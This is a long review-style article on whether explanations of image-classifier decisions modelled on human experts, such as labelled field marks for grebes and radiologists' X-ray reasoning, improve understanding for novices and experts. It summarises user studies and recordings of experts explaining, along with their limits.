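# Explanations modelled on human experts and whether they improve understanding for novices and experts

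## What expert-modelled explanations are and what understanding means here

An expert-modelled explanation is an explanation of a machine's decision whose content or form comes from the way human experts justify the same kind of decision. It belongs to explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for the decisions of machine-learning systems. Most methods in the field report something about the machine's workings, but some researchers start from human experts instead. Radiologists, birdwatchers and driving instructors regularly justify their judgements by pointing at the telling features, naming them and explaining what they rule out, and these researchers hold that a machine's output should come with the same kind of justification. Experiments are needed to find out whether such an explanation helps the person who receives it, called the explainee.

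The western grebe is a large waterbird with a long neck and a black cap. Suppose a program labels a photograph "western grebe" and the user wants to know why. The program might return a heatmap, which is the same photograph with red laid over the areas that most influenced the output. If the red covers the head, the user learns that the head mattered, but not whether it was the bill, the eye or the cap, or what about them mattered.

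Labelled arrows, which are common in field guides and medical journals, give more information. One arrow points to the face with the label "black cap reaches below the eye", and another points to the bill with "dull greenish yellow". Birdwatchers call such features field marks, and these two help distinguish the western grebe from Clark's grebe, a very similar species that often swims in the same flocks. According to All About Birds' *Western Grebe Similar Species Comparison*, Clark's has a brighter yellow bill and a cap that doesn't surround the eye. This makes the eye look isolated in the white face, according to *Clark's Grebe* on eBird, an online birding database. An expert can also explain when a bird should be left unidentified. In winter the western's crown fades to grey around the eye, and eBird advises against identifying some intermediate birds, which a colour overlay can't convey.

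### Classifiers, heatmaps and concept bottlenecks

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and scores every category on a fixed list. Its answer is the category with the highest score. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, called weights, start out random. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over thousands of pictures with known answers until the scores come out right. Soltani, Kaufman and Pazzani (2022), in *User-Centric Enhancements to Explainable AI Algorithms for Image Classification*, describe the usual design for images, the convolutional network. Layers of small filters sweep across the picture and record where patterns occur, pooling layers shrink those records by merging neighbouring pixels, and a final layer converts the result into category scores. Ordinary training does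 not require any of these stages to correspond to a feature such as a cap or a bill.

Researchers produce heatmaps in two main ways. Grad-CAM uses the activity of units in a hidden layer to highlight the regions of the picture that counted towards the chosen class. LIME alters patches of the picture, runs the classifier again and colours the patches according to how much the output changed, so it needs no access to the network's interior. With either method, as Müller (2024) notes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, a heatmap can show where in the image the relevant information lies but not what the network does with it. A user of a bird-identification app, interviewed for *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), made the same complaint: "Yes it's important, but why was it important?"

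A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two steps. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks whose first part, *g*, turns an image *x* into a list of predicted features that people can name, *ĉ = g(x)*. The second part, *f*, predicts the answer from that list alone, *ŷ = f(ĉ)*. For birds, the list held 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and for knee X-rays, ten graded findings such as bone spurs and narrowed joint spaces. A person can intervene by changing the predicted features. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and see how the predicted severity of the arthritis changes.

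The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for an ordinary network, and its average error on the knees was slightly smaller (0.418 against 0.441, on a four-level scale of severity). However, the basic design doesn't show where a feature is, so a score for "bone spur" comes without the spur's location. A score can also draw on a different part of the image from the one it names. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found bird models whose scores for wing and tail features drew on the head.

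### The 2022 proposal

The fullest case for copying experts comes from a group at the University of California, San Diego, who had worked with specialists in radiology, ophthalmology and bird identification. Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, made four complaints against heatmaps as explanations for ordinary users. (They had no quarrel with heatmaps for developers, who can use them to catch a classifier that depends on an irrelevant part of the picture.)

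They first objected that experts do not typically make heatmaps to communicate with other people. In several years of reading medical journals and bird guides, they had not seen one outside discussions of deep learning. This is true, but it only describes current practice, which might lag behind a useful invention. They also argued that users do not seem to prefer heatmaps, citing ratings by 21 expert birdwatchers who favoured labelled arrows.

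The complaint that researchers rarely compare heatmaps with alternatives, either quantitatively or in experiments with real users, is out of date. Two years after it was made, Müller collected 68 studies, all with some comparison condition. Some found that heatmaps improved people's performance, but null effects and even negative effects were common.

The remaining complaint is the most interesting because it is about the network, so better heatmaps would not resolve it. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights, and ran Grad-CAM on both with the same photograph of a bird. Birdwatchers use two field marks to tell that bird from similar ones. One network's heatmap highlighted the first mark, and the other network's heatmap highlighted the second. The difference came from the networks, not from Grad-CAM. A network that can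 separate two species by one feature gains nothing in training by finding another, so it learns one sufficient way to classify them and does not learn the others.

Pazzani and colleagues say that in such a case, users who care more about telling the birds apart than about how a particular network works should see both field marks. That is a reasonable thing to want, but it is a large concession, because the explanation would then include a feature that the network did not use. Much of the disagreement about expert-modelled explanations is about whether to include such features.

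From the complaints the group derived six goals for explainable AI:

- It should produce explanations like those of experts.
- Evaluators should judge those explanations by whether anyone can tell them from a human expert's.
- The explanations should meet users' expectations of what is helpful.
- They should both locate the distinguishing features and identify them.
- They should adapt to the user's knowledge and experience.
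- They should help novices learn to be experts.

An explanation that meets one of these goals may not meet the others. A radiologist's remark to a colleague may be expert but of no use to a first-year student, and what users expect to help them may not help. The paper reports user studies for the goals on expectations and on locating features but, by its own account, presents no evidence for adapting explanations to the user. It aims for systems that supply the "what" as well as the "where", and leaves causes, the "why", for later work.

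### The imitation test

The second goal is based on Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. According to *A Human-Centric Assessment Framework for AI* (2022), Edward Feigenbaum narrowed the game in 2003 to a single specialist field, with a specialist as judge. Felix Biessmann and Viktor Treu applied the game to explanations in 2021. Their participants sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and the people who supplied the human explanations had to mark the three most relevant words. Pazzani and colleagues objected that this made people perform like machines, because a human reader might want to say that a review is sarcastic, which three marked words cannot convey. They wanted the machine to perform like the expert instead.

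They also conceded that the test might be premature, because the systems of 2022 could either locate regions or name features, but not both. For written text, that concern largely no longer applies. In *The detectability paradox*, medical experts who tried to tell machine-written medical reports from human ones were right 58% to 61% of the time, not far above guessing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists similar failures among spine surgeons reading personal statements and psychotherapists reading mental-health advice. However, radiologists in *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026) identified unedited AI reports with an accuracy of 0.85, which fell to 0.46 only after people had edited the reports. None of these studies quite carries out the test the San Diego group had in mind, because they all used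 prose rather than an arrow on a scan with a reason attached.

Passing the test would show that a machine's explanations have the content and manner the judges expect of an expert. How much this result means depends on the judges, since a novice will miss a misused term that a specialist would catch. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of Turing tests with more than 3,800 human interrogators, distinguishes two reasons a judge can fail to detect a machine. The output may contain no usable trace of its origin, or the judge may overlook a trace that is there. Either reason could explain a pass before a single panel.

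Passing would not show that the machine reached its answer for the reasons given. The same study also used language models as interrogators, and GPT-5's explanations of its judgements only partly matched the features that predicted them. Human interrogators' explanations matched better, but *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (2021) rates people's ability to explain their own individual decisions accurately as "moderate at best". A machine that imitated an expert perfectly would reproduce that weakness.

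Passing also would not show that anybody learns from the explanation, since many genuine experts are poor teachers. Failing is hard to interpret because if a machine's explanations were regularly clearer or more accurate than an expert's, a sharp judge could use that difference to identify the machine. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), raters who did not know the origin of the reports found 84.5% of the best model's reports acceptable, compared with 74.3% of the radiologists'. Most of the other models did no better than the radiologists, or did worse.

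### What the definition takes in

An expert-modelled explanation accompanies a machine's decision and has content or form taken from expert practice. Content means the choice of features and of the alternative to rule out, while form covers such things as arrows, technical terms and the order of presentation. The explanation can copy only part of what an expert does. For example, *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning* (2023) breaks a radiologist's explanation into a region of the image, a finding in the language of the field, an impression of what the finding means and, sometimes, the next clinical step. A system that copied only the pairing of region and finding would still qualify. The definition doesn't require an explanation to be faithful, that is, to report correctly what produced the machine's output.

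Everyday language is not enough. Pazzani and colleagues take an example from research on self-driving cars, where paid crowd workers had annotated videos and a system learned to produce sentences such as one saying that the vehicle slowed because the light was red. Anyone can follow that sentence, but it takes no expertise to produce. The group would sooner record driving instructors as they teach, and they give as a better model the advice to leave extra distance behind a driver who brakes a lot, so as not to run into the car. (Their sample came from wikiHow and not from an instructor, which says something about how little recorded material there was to copy.)

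Explanations that trace the machine's computation also fall outside the definition unless they borrow something from experts. Examples are a plain Grad-CAM heatmap and a list of input features with importance scores. Pazzani and colleagues call this style developer-centric. Some explanations both trace the computation and borrow from experts. In a concept bottleneck model, the named features come from practitioners and the model uses them to get from image to answer, which is much of the design's appeal.

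### Four degrees of imitation

Explanations said to be modelled on experts imitate quite different things, so a result for one kind may not hold for another.

The most literal kind displays recorded text of what specialists have said about a case or category alongside the system's verdict. These reasons come from experts, but their only connection with the system may be the verdict. For example, a classifier might show the same text about western grebes whenever it answers "western grebe", whatever the network responded to in the photograph.

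Other researchers copy a design from guidebooks or teaching and fill it in for each case. Labelled arrows are the standard example. When Pazzani and colleagues taught students to tell similar birds apart, they drew even the competing heatmaps by hand, to make them as good as possible. Such a study can show which design helps learners more, but not whether a machine can produce it.

Models trained on experts' annotations generate the named features themselves. Examples include concept bottleneck models and a network that Pazzani and colleagues trained to predict a bird's species together with features such as wing pattern and bill size. They gave the network no information about where the features were. They then used Grad-CAM to find the pixels that mattered for predicting a feature such as a wingbar, so the explanation begins to include both the feature's name and its location.

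The annotations differ in how much expertise went into them. Radiologists assessed the knee findings that Koh and colleagues used. The bird attributes are the sort birders talk about, but according to Saralajew and colleagues, a single crowd worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk, rather than an expert, annotated each photograph. Koh and colleagues then reduced noise in the labels by majority vote, so if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as having them, even if its wings were out of sight.

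At the loosest end are heatmaps that researchers alter so that they resemble what experts point to. Soltani and colleagues started from the habit of contrast. For a photograph of a western grebe they compute one heatmap of the evidence for "western grebe" and another of the evidence for "Clark's grebe", and subtract the second from the first pixel by pixel:

*D(p) = H*<sub>western</sub>*(p) − H*<sub>Clark's</sub>*(p)*

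Here *H(p)* is the importance of pixel *p* for the class in question. Areas that support both species equally cancel out, leaving the evidence for this bird and against the similar species. Their other change addresses the problem of the two networks that each found a different field mark. They trained 11 networks and averaged the heatmaps, which restores useful features that a single network may miss and fades irrelevant ones that appear only occasionally. Experts supply no words or labels for either method. The explainee still sees patches of colour, but in places that a birdwatcher would be more likely to choose.

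### Understanding the subject and understanding the system

Researchers use "improves understanding" in at least two senses. One is understanding the domain, which means being able to judge new cases without help, such as identifying the grebe species in an unfamiliar photograph. The other is understanding the system, which means being able to tell what it relied on, what it will do next and when it is wrong.

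A user can know how to identify the grebes without knowing how the network does it, or the reverse. A network might tell the grebes apart by the bill alone, while a user has learned both field marks, the bill and the cap, from labelled arrows. That user can now identify grebes, but will wrongly expect the network to do badly on a photograph in which only the bill is clear. Another user might know that the network relies on bill colour, and so predict mistakes in yellow evening light, but be unable to identify a grebe on the water.

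"Novice" can mean someone new to AI or someone new to the subject being judged. *Better Together?* (2024) uses "AI novices" for people who may use AI products but have little or no expertise in machine learning. Most radiologists would fit that description, but they are not novices at reading X-rays. In this report, a novice has little knowledge of the subject being judged, an intermediate has some, and a domain expert has extensive knowledge, regardless of how much they know about AI.

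In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) draw a second distinction, independent of the first, between comprehension (knowing that) and enabledness (knowing how). Comprehension is knowledge a person can put into words, and enabledness is the ability to do or decide something. Both range from shallow to deep, and in their scheme a novice is shallow in both and an expert deep in both. Native speakers of English have enabledness with little comprehension when they choose correctly between "I eat" and "I am eating", since most cannot state the rule. Someone who has read extensively about spinning wheels but never practised has comprehension with little enabledness.

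Knowing that the western grebe's cap surrounds the eye is comprehension of the domain, and being able to pick out the bird in a mixed flock is enabledness. For the system, comprehension may be knowing that the network relies on the bill, and enabledness may be knowing how to spot the photographs it will get wrong. Buschmeier and colleagues think that the two forms usually grow together and that extreme cases are rare. That is plausible for their examples, programming and grammar. The two may be less closely linked in visual recognition, because someone can memorise a field mark in a minute but need weeks to learn to see it reliably at a distance.

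### What the usual measures can show

Studies in this field report many different outcomes, often under the single heading of understanding or usefulness.

| Measure | What participants do | What a good result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Score an explanation for clarity, helpfulness or satisfaction | Preference and the feeling of understanding |
| Trust | Report confidence in the machine, or accept and reject its answers | An attitude; understanding of the system only if acceptance follows the machine's actual accuracy |
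| Accuracy with help | Judge cases with the machine's answer and explanation in view | How well person and machine do together; neither kind of understanding by itself |
| Trials to learn | Guess, see the right answer with an explanation, and repeat up to a set score | Understanding the domain (knowing how), for cases like those in the training |
| Unaided later performance | Judge new cases after the explanations are gone | Understanding the domain that outlasts the help |
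| Transfer | Judge cases that differ from those studied | Deeper understanding of the domain |
| Predicting the machine | Say what the machine will answer or where it will err | Understanding the system (knowing how) |

Accuracy with help is the easiest of these measures to misread. If the machine is usually right, people can raise their scores by agreeing with it, with or without an explanation. A pattern in Müller's review is consistent with this. In image-classification tasks, heatmaps usually helped people only when the machine's prediction was correct. In tasks about the machine, such as predicting its output or detecting its biases, heatmaps usually helped when the prediction was wrong. Benefits were also less common in the classification tasks, which are closer to what a doctor or a birdwatcher has to do.

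Teaching people and then testing them comes closer to measuring their understanding of the domain. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), researchers trained people to tell bird species apart using example photographs. Some people also saw highlighted regions showing which part of one bird would have to change for it to look more like the other, and they did better at the task than those who didn't.

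Studies use different tasks to measure how well people understand an AI system. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, found that medical experts who had seen explanations built from selected examples could predict an AI's diagnoses of collapsed lung. Their trust was also informative, in that they were more likely to approve the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. In *I-CEE* (2023), choosing example images to suit each user's expertise made people better at predicting a classifier's outputs. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a narrower gain. Heatmaps helped participants learn about some specific image features that the network was sensitive to. None of these three results shows whether participants got better at reading an X-ray or a photograph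 themselves.

The behavioural measures all mainly capture knowing how to do something. To measure knowing that something is true, researchers have to ask people to state or summarise what they have learned. Buschmeier and colleagues suggest pairing a task with a questionnaire to identify people who succeed at the task but cannot say why, which indicates shallow comprehension.

Ratings are easy to collect, which no doubt helps explain why they are so often used in place of other measures. Müller notes that heatmaps have often raised people's reported trust without improving their joint performance with the machine, and that people can rate one explanation method above another yet perform worse with it. Conversely, earlier work cited in *Better Together?* found that showing people a fully transparent model can improve their measured understanding while they feel they understand less.

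### More satisfying and less comprehensible

Ratings of expert-modelled explanations call for particular caution because experts use technical terms. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants on how such terms affect people who do not know them. Participants used seven-point scales to rate explanations of scientific curiosities, such as why some candy gives off sparks when crushed.

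The first three experiments compared explanations of different quality. A circular explanation only restated the fact that crushing the candy can result in visible light. A complete one went through the steps from cause to effect, and a minimal one lay in between. Each came in a plain version, a version with jargon added and a version with jargon in place of plain words. In circular explanations, replacing plain words with jargon about colliding "charged leptons" raised satisfaction by 0.40 points and lowered comprehensibility by 0.48. Adding the jargon to the plain text raised satisfaction by 0.68 and left comprehensibility about the same. Jargon never made minimal or complete explanations more satisfying, and it always made them less comprehensible, by 0.55 to 0.94 points.

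Cruz and Lombrozo's explanation is that lay readers notice a gap in a circular explanation and assume that an authoritative term fills it. Jargon did make circular explanations seem to have less missing, and this change accounted statistically for part or all of the rise in satisfaction. Invented terms also worked, so readers were not relying on knowledge of what the terms meant. For example, an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases became more satisfying when it included the made-up word "dryholysis".

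The effect shrank when people answered a follow-up question or wrote their own explanation. Satisfaction with the jargon versions fell by 0.42 points after they wrote one. In a subsample of participants who wrote good explanations, only 22.3% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. The writers who had dropped the jargon were poor at predicting how good others would find their explanations. Their forecasts had almost no correlation with a new group's ratings before they tried to explain (0.06), and only a weak one afterwards (0.16).

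Applying these results to machine decisions about images requires some care, because the participants saw neither. They also rated comprehensibility themselves, so "understood less" means that they reported understanding less. An arrow labelled "septal thickening" on a chest X-ray at least shows a novice where to look, which a circular sentence about candy does not, so labelled images may be less prone to the illusion. But a novice who rates the X-ray explanation highly may be doing what the readers of "dryholysis" did, and the rating alone would not show whether this was so.

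## How human experts explain a decision

Making a machine explain itself like an expert requires a record of how experts explain their decisions, and few researchers have made one. The most detailed record for images comes from radiology. In *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2022) recorded 13 practitioners explaining chest X-rays and counted the kinds of information they gave. The two researchers were not neutral, since Kaufman belonged to the San Diego group that proposed copying experts and they wrote the paper to show where heatmaps fall short. *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning* draws on the same 13 people, so it is not an independent result.

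### The radiology study

Seven of the participants were attending radiologists, who are fully qualified specialists, and the other six were residents, doctors still training in the specialty. Their experience ranged from the first year of residency to 25 years of practice. Each spent 90 minutes on a video call explaining about 12 X-rays of patients who might have COVID-19, as if someone had brought them the image and asked for a second opinion. The researchers told them that every patient had symptoms such as cough, fever and shortness of breath.

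Before each image, the researchers also told participants whether to address their explanation to an attending radiologist, a resident midway through training or a medical student on a radiology rotation. No listener was present. Kaufman and Kirsh wanted one-way explanations because the radiology AI systems of the time did not hold conversations. Half of the images appeared more than once with different listeners, so the researchers could compare explanations of the same image. Participants said the arrangement felt natural.

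Kaufman and Kirsh then split the transcripts into segments of a word or short phrase and sorted them by the kind of information they carried. They used standard radiology glossaries to identify technical terms and a list from earlier research to identify hedges, words that express doubt. Each distinct term counted once per explanation, and stronger hedges counted for more than weaker ones. The paper doesn't report whether a second coder would have split the transcripts the same way.

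### One X-ray explanation, step by step

The paper illustrates its seven kinds of segment with a simplified explanation of a suspected COVID-19 case. The radiologist begins by pointing at a region of the image and calling it "this blob". The gesture and the everyday word are enough to get both people looking at the same place, and a heatmap can do that much too.

The radiologist then names the blob "ground glass opacity", which means a hazy patch of lung. This is a finding, a statement in professional language of what is visible. The radiologist adds that the hazy shape identifies it. Kaufman and Kirsh class this remark as an elaboration because some listeners will not need it. The technical name also gives a trained listener a better idea than "blob" does of what might be wrong, because radiologists associate ground glass with infection, chronic disease of the lung tissue and acute damage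 to the air sacs.

The radiologist infers an impression, a conclusion about disease, from the finding. In this case the impression is an infection such as COVID-19. The supporting elaboration is that there is a pandemic, which is evidence from outside the image. The impression leads to next steps, here ordering a CT scan.

The other kinds of segment can come at any point. The radiologist hedges by saying that the blob "might be" ground glass, so the doubt is about the finding itself. Doubt about what ground glass means for this patient would call for a different response. AI systems usually attach one probability to the whole answer, so the user can't tell which step is uncertain. In the paper's example, a heatmap comes with the label "pulmonary edema" and the figure 0.824. The radiologist also mentions an alternative, that the blob is an imaging artefact, and ends by commenting on the process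 of interpretation, saying that in that case the tops of the lungs would be the next place to check.

Most of the recorded explanations moved in roughly this order, from the image to the conclusion, but the participants did not always think in that order. One described starting with a hypothesis from the patient's symptoms and then searching the image for evidence. Another looked first for areas that seemed "off". The order is therefore at least partly a way of presenting a decision, so a machine that copied it might not reproduce how experts reach their decisions.

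### Explaining to a colleague, a resident and a student

Participants rated the expertise they expected each kind of listener to have, from 1 (none) to 7. The ratings fell steeply from attending radiologists to students, and the explanations changed with the expected expertise.

| Average | To an attending radiologist | To a resident | To a medical student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed knowledge of terms (1–7) | 6.2 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
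| Presumed knowledge of how to interpret X-rays (1–7) | 5.8 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Total words | 110 | 151 | 280 |
| Finding terms | 1.72 | 2.13 | 2.64 |
| Elaborations of findings | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.85 |
| Impression terms | 3.21 | 3.53 | 4.31 |
| Elaborations of impressions | 1.59 | 2.00 | 2.64 |
| Next steps | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Hedges (weighted) | 7.95 | 10.40 | 12.72 |
| Remarks on the process | 0.31 | 0.53 | 2.67 |

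The radiologists used more technical terms with students than with attending radiologists, and gave students much more help in understanding them. Explanations for students contained about 50% more finding terms, eight times as many elaborations of findings, and almost nine times as many remarks on the process.

The hedging figures are harder to interpret because students heard more hedges in total, but in explanations that were two and a half times as long. Dividing the averages gives about 7 weighted hedges per 100 words in explanations to attending radiologists and about 4.5 in explanations to students, so by this measure the radiologists sounded more certain with students.

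Kaufman and Kirsh tested the differences with a statistical model that accounted for variation between speakers and between images. All eight counts differed significantly between attending radiologists and students, but only elaborations of findings differed significantly between attending radiologists and residents. The researchers suggest that residents are already close to experts, and that a rarer disease might have separated the two groups more because everyone knew COVID-19 well by then. They mention no correction for multiple comparisons, so the smaller differences, such as the one in next steps, are open to doubt.

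They also conclude that every listener needs a baseline of information, because every kind of segment appeared in explanations to all three audiences. The averages don't really support this. Explanations to attending radiologists averaged 0.36 next steps, so most contained none. The counts also record what speakers chose to include, which may be more or less than a listener needs.

### Why a student gets a lesson

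According to Kaufman and Kirsh, novices tend to treat an explanation as a chance to learn, whereas experts do not. A radiologist who asks a colleague for a second opinion wants to settle one case. The radiologist already knows what ground glass looks like and needs to hear only where the colleague sees it and what it suggests. Kaufman and Kirsh draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation requires and no more.

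A student also needs to learn how to read future X-rays. Advice on recognising ground glass, or on the order in which to examine a chest, will be useful for later patients too. Some of what a student wants may be unrelated to the case, such as how to write a report. The longer explanation therefore answers a different question from the shorter one, and a system could not produce it just by adding detail about the image.

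The sharp rise in remarks on the process fits this account. But no students took part, so the counts reflect only what radiologists think students want.

An experiment in *Coordinating Gesture, Word, and Diagram* found a similar pattern among non-experts. Thirty students at a teachers' college studied diagrams of the circulatory system and the rock cycle, then explained both to a camera. Half imagined that a specialist was watching, and the other half imagined a second-grader. Explanations of the circulatory system contained 1,067 units of information for the children and 551 for the specialists. For the rock cycle, the counts were 1,023 and 577. Speakers addressing children usually began with a general introduction, and they repeated themselves more, using both the diagram and a second model that they sketched in the air.

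According to the paper, explaining to a novice is like teaching, and explaining to an expert is like a student showing a teacher what they know. The second comparison fits radiology poorly, because an attending radiologist who gives a colleague a second opinion is not being tested. The experiment also can't separate the effects of knowledge from those of age, because all the novices were children.

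### The Bell's vireo

Pazzani and colleagues also recorded experts, and they quote a birdwatcher identifying a Bell's vireo, a small, plain songbird. The birdwatcher names the bird first and then justifies the answer at two levels of classification. To show that the bird is some kind of vireo, the birdwatcher circles its legs, which are stronger and thicker than a warbler's, and its bill, which is slightly thicker.

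The birdwatcher next explains which vireo it is. The bird has only faint "spectacles" (pale markings around the eyes), a broken eye ring, weak wing bars, a longish tail and a plain greyish colour with perhaps a little green. The birdwatcher then compares it with the gray vireo, the species it is most likely to be mistaken for. The gray vireo tends to have just the broken eye ring, and it lacks the greenish wash on the back, wings and tail.

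Each of these contrasts depends on which other bird is being considered. Thick legs count against a warbler but don't help distinguish one vireo from another. A heatmap of the legs, eye and back would not show which feature counts against which alternative.

Most of the features are also weak evidence on their own, and the birdwatcher repeatedly says "kind of". Doctors face the same difficulty when diagnosing a blackout. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, point out that no single symptom reliably separates an epileptic seizure from a faint or a psychogenic seizure. Doctors therefore combine weaker arguments for one diagnosis with reasons to exclude the others. The researchers based one of their explanation templates on this habit, giving two features that make one rival diagnosis unlikely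 and then two that do the same for the other.

In a second San Diego recording, a radiologist explains an X-ray that shows probable metastatic cancer. The radiologist also states the conclusion early, then outlines the nodules and describes them as dense, numerous and varied in size. The radiologist draws a line next to a probable enlarged lymph node to show where the normal edge of the aorta, the body's main artery, would probably run. This lets the listener compare the X-ray with how a healthy one would look. Both recordings are only illustrations, because Pazzani and colleagues left a full analysis of their interviews for later.

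### Explaining actions

Experts' explanations look different when they are explaining what somebody is doing. Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017), in *How the Experts Do It*, studied commentators on StarCraft II, a computer game in which two players build armies and fight for territory in real time. They took one game from each of 10 professional matches, with 16 commentators working in pairs. They then sorted 1,024 explanations by the question or questions each implicitly answered.

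| Implicit question | Explanations |
|---|---|
| What is happening, or what did the player do? | 595 |
| What could happen, or could have happened? | 376 |
| How should one play? | 233 |
| How good was that action? | 112 |
| Why did the player do that? | 27 |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 |

The researchers were surprised that under 3% of the commentators' explanations gave a "why", because in earlier work that they cite, 19% of people asked about an intelligent system had wanted that kind of explanation. One possible reason is that followers of professional matches know the game well and are rarely puzzled by a move. Another is that commentators have little time to explain why something happened while the game continues. To explain why a player is building air defences, for example, a commentator has to go back to the moment when the player spotted enemy aircraft.

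Commentators often gave reasons more briefly by stating general rules. One pair remarked that a player with four enemy units across the map has to produce more fighters, which means fewer workers. From this rule, the audience can understand why this player has so few workers without hearing a review of the player's decisions. The explanation may be wrong, though, because this particular player could have had another reason.

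Commentators can see the whole map when they explain players' decisions, but each player sees only the areas near their own units. The commentators switched to one player's view 36 times, 29 of them to judge what that player had learned by scouting. An explanation of an action has to consider what the player knew at the time, which is hardly a problem when two people look at the same X-ray.

A driving instructor who talks while driving can report reasons directly. *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues, 2022) analysed three hours of commentary by one advanced instructor in London, including 87 stops and 60 lane changes. The instructor usually began with an observation, choosing the most relevant if there were several, and specified the kind of road user, what it was doing and where it was. The instructor then stated the plan, sometimes with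 the traffic rule behind it, and made general remarks after the manoeuvre. The instructor also described what would have happened under a different choice, for example that going round a bus would have left the car stuck behind another vehicle.

This is close to what the San Diego group had asked for, except that the instructor was thinking aloud, not teaching a learner. *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance* (2024) came closer to real lessons. It modelled its AI driving coach on four racing experts, two of whom were filmed while instructing.

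### Experts with real listeners

In hospitals, radiologists explain their results to the doctors who ordered the images, whereas most of the experts above spoke to nobody in particular. *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 such doctors about these explanations. Both groups said that radiologists most often explain a result by comparing the image with the patient's earlier images or with another kind of scan. Eighteen respondents also mentioned giving more alternative diagnoses. None of Kaufman and Kirsh's seven kinds of segment is a comparison with an earlier image, probably because their participants had only single X-rays. A system modelled on those segments alone would leave out what may be the most common kind of explanation in practice.

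The best source on how experts explain in conversation is a series of magazine videos. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) analysed 65 dialogues from the series, in which 13 experts each explain one topic, such as black holes, to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a fellow expert. The experts used 14% of their turns to find out what the listener already knew and 7% to check whether the listener had understood. The listeners also explained things themselves in over a third of their turns.

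In the dialogues, questions that check knowledge or understanding became rarer as the listener's expertise rose. Turns that simply gave information rose from 34% with children to 53% with colleagues, and talk of related topics rose from 8% to 31%. In the radiology study, students got the extra material instead, but a colleague on camera has no patient waiting and has time to digress. These experts were also explaining subjects rather than decisions, and the videos appear to have been lightly cut.

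People seem to check what the other person knows and understands much less often in everyday explanations. *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations* (Alshomary, Lange and colleagues, 2024) compared the expert videos with 399 written exchanges from an internet forum where people ask for simple explanations. Tests of prior knowledge made up 7.2% of turns in the videos and 0.5% on the forum. Tests of understanding made up 3.6% of turns in the videos and 0.5% on the forum.

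Annotators also scored each forum exchange for how clearly the person asking had understood. Checks appeared mostly in the lowest-scoring exchanges, perhaps because people on the forum check only after an explanation has failed. There were just 17 checks of each kind, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. The expert dialogues have no such scores, so it is unknown whether the experts' more frequent checks helped their listeners.

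## What learners gain from experts' own explanations

People who argue for copying experts assume that experts' own explanations help those who receive them. Most of the evidence comes from research on teaching, where learners study an expert's explanation and then take a test. One experiment, reported in *Making Expert Decisions Easier to Fathom* (Hegdé and Bart, 2018), is closer to using an image classifier. Hegdé and Bart trained people to sort pictures into two categories, then gave the trained people's answers and written explanations to others.

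### Explaining how to sort artificial shapes

The pictures showed "digital embryos", grey computer-generated objects unlike anything people know. Hegdé and Bart defined two categories, P and Q, each by an average shape and a range of variation around it, and made them so similar that nobody could tell them apart without practice. Untrained participants were therefore complete novices, and the experts' knowledge came entirely from the experiment.

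On each training trial, participants saw an embryo labelled P, an embryo labelled Q and an unlabelled embryo between them. They chose a category for the middle one and then saw the right answer, but nobody told them what to look for. They continued until they were about 80% correct in three consecutive blocks of 40 trials, which took an average of 19 blocks over about 16 days.

The newly trained experts then sorted more embryos without feedback and explained each answer in writing. Hegdé and Bart asked for explanations that would let someone who had never seen the categories do the task. Other participants saw the same three embryos with the expert's answer, the explanation, both or neither, and sorted the middle one themselves.

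| What untrained users saw besides the embryos | Accuracy when told it came from experts | Accuracy when told it came from novices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance | Chance |
| Explanation only | Above chance | Chance |
| Answer only | Higher than with the explanation only | Chance |
| Answer and explanation | No higher than with the answer only | Chance |

The explanations helped modestly, and only when users didn't have the answer. Hegdé and Bart suggest that users who had the answer followed it rather than make the extra effort of working through the explanation. An image classifier normally gives its answer along with any explanation, so the bottom row most resembles explainable AI.

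Users did make some use of the explanations, though. In another experiment, Hegdé and Bart secretly shuffled the experts' answers so that they no longer matched the explanations. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance. It dropped to chance only when they also shuffled the P and Q labels on the example embryos, so that users could no longer check an explanation against the pictures.

The results in the table come from only four untrained users, out of the study's 13 participants. Each user judged many embryos, and the paper's error bars combine variation across blocks of trials and across people, so the results look more precise than a sample of four allows. Hegdé and Bart also measured accuracy only while users could see the help, so they didn't test whether reading explanations made anyone better at sorting embryos afterwards. No larger replication seems to have appeared by late 2026.

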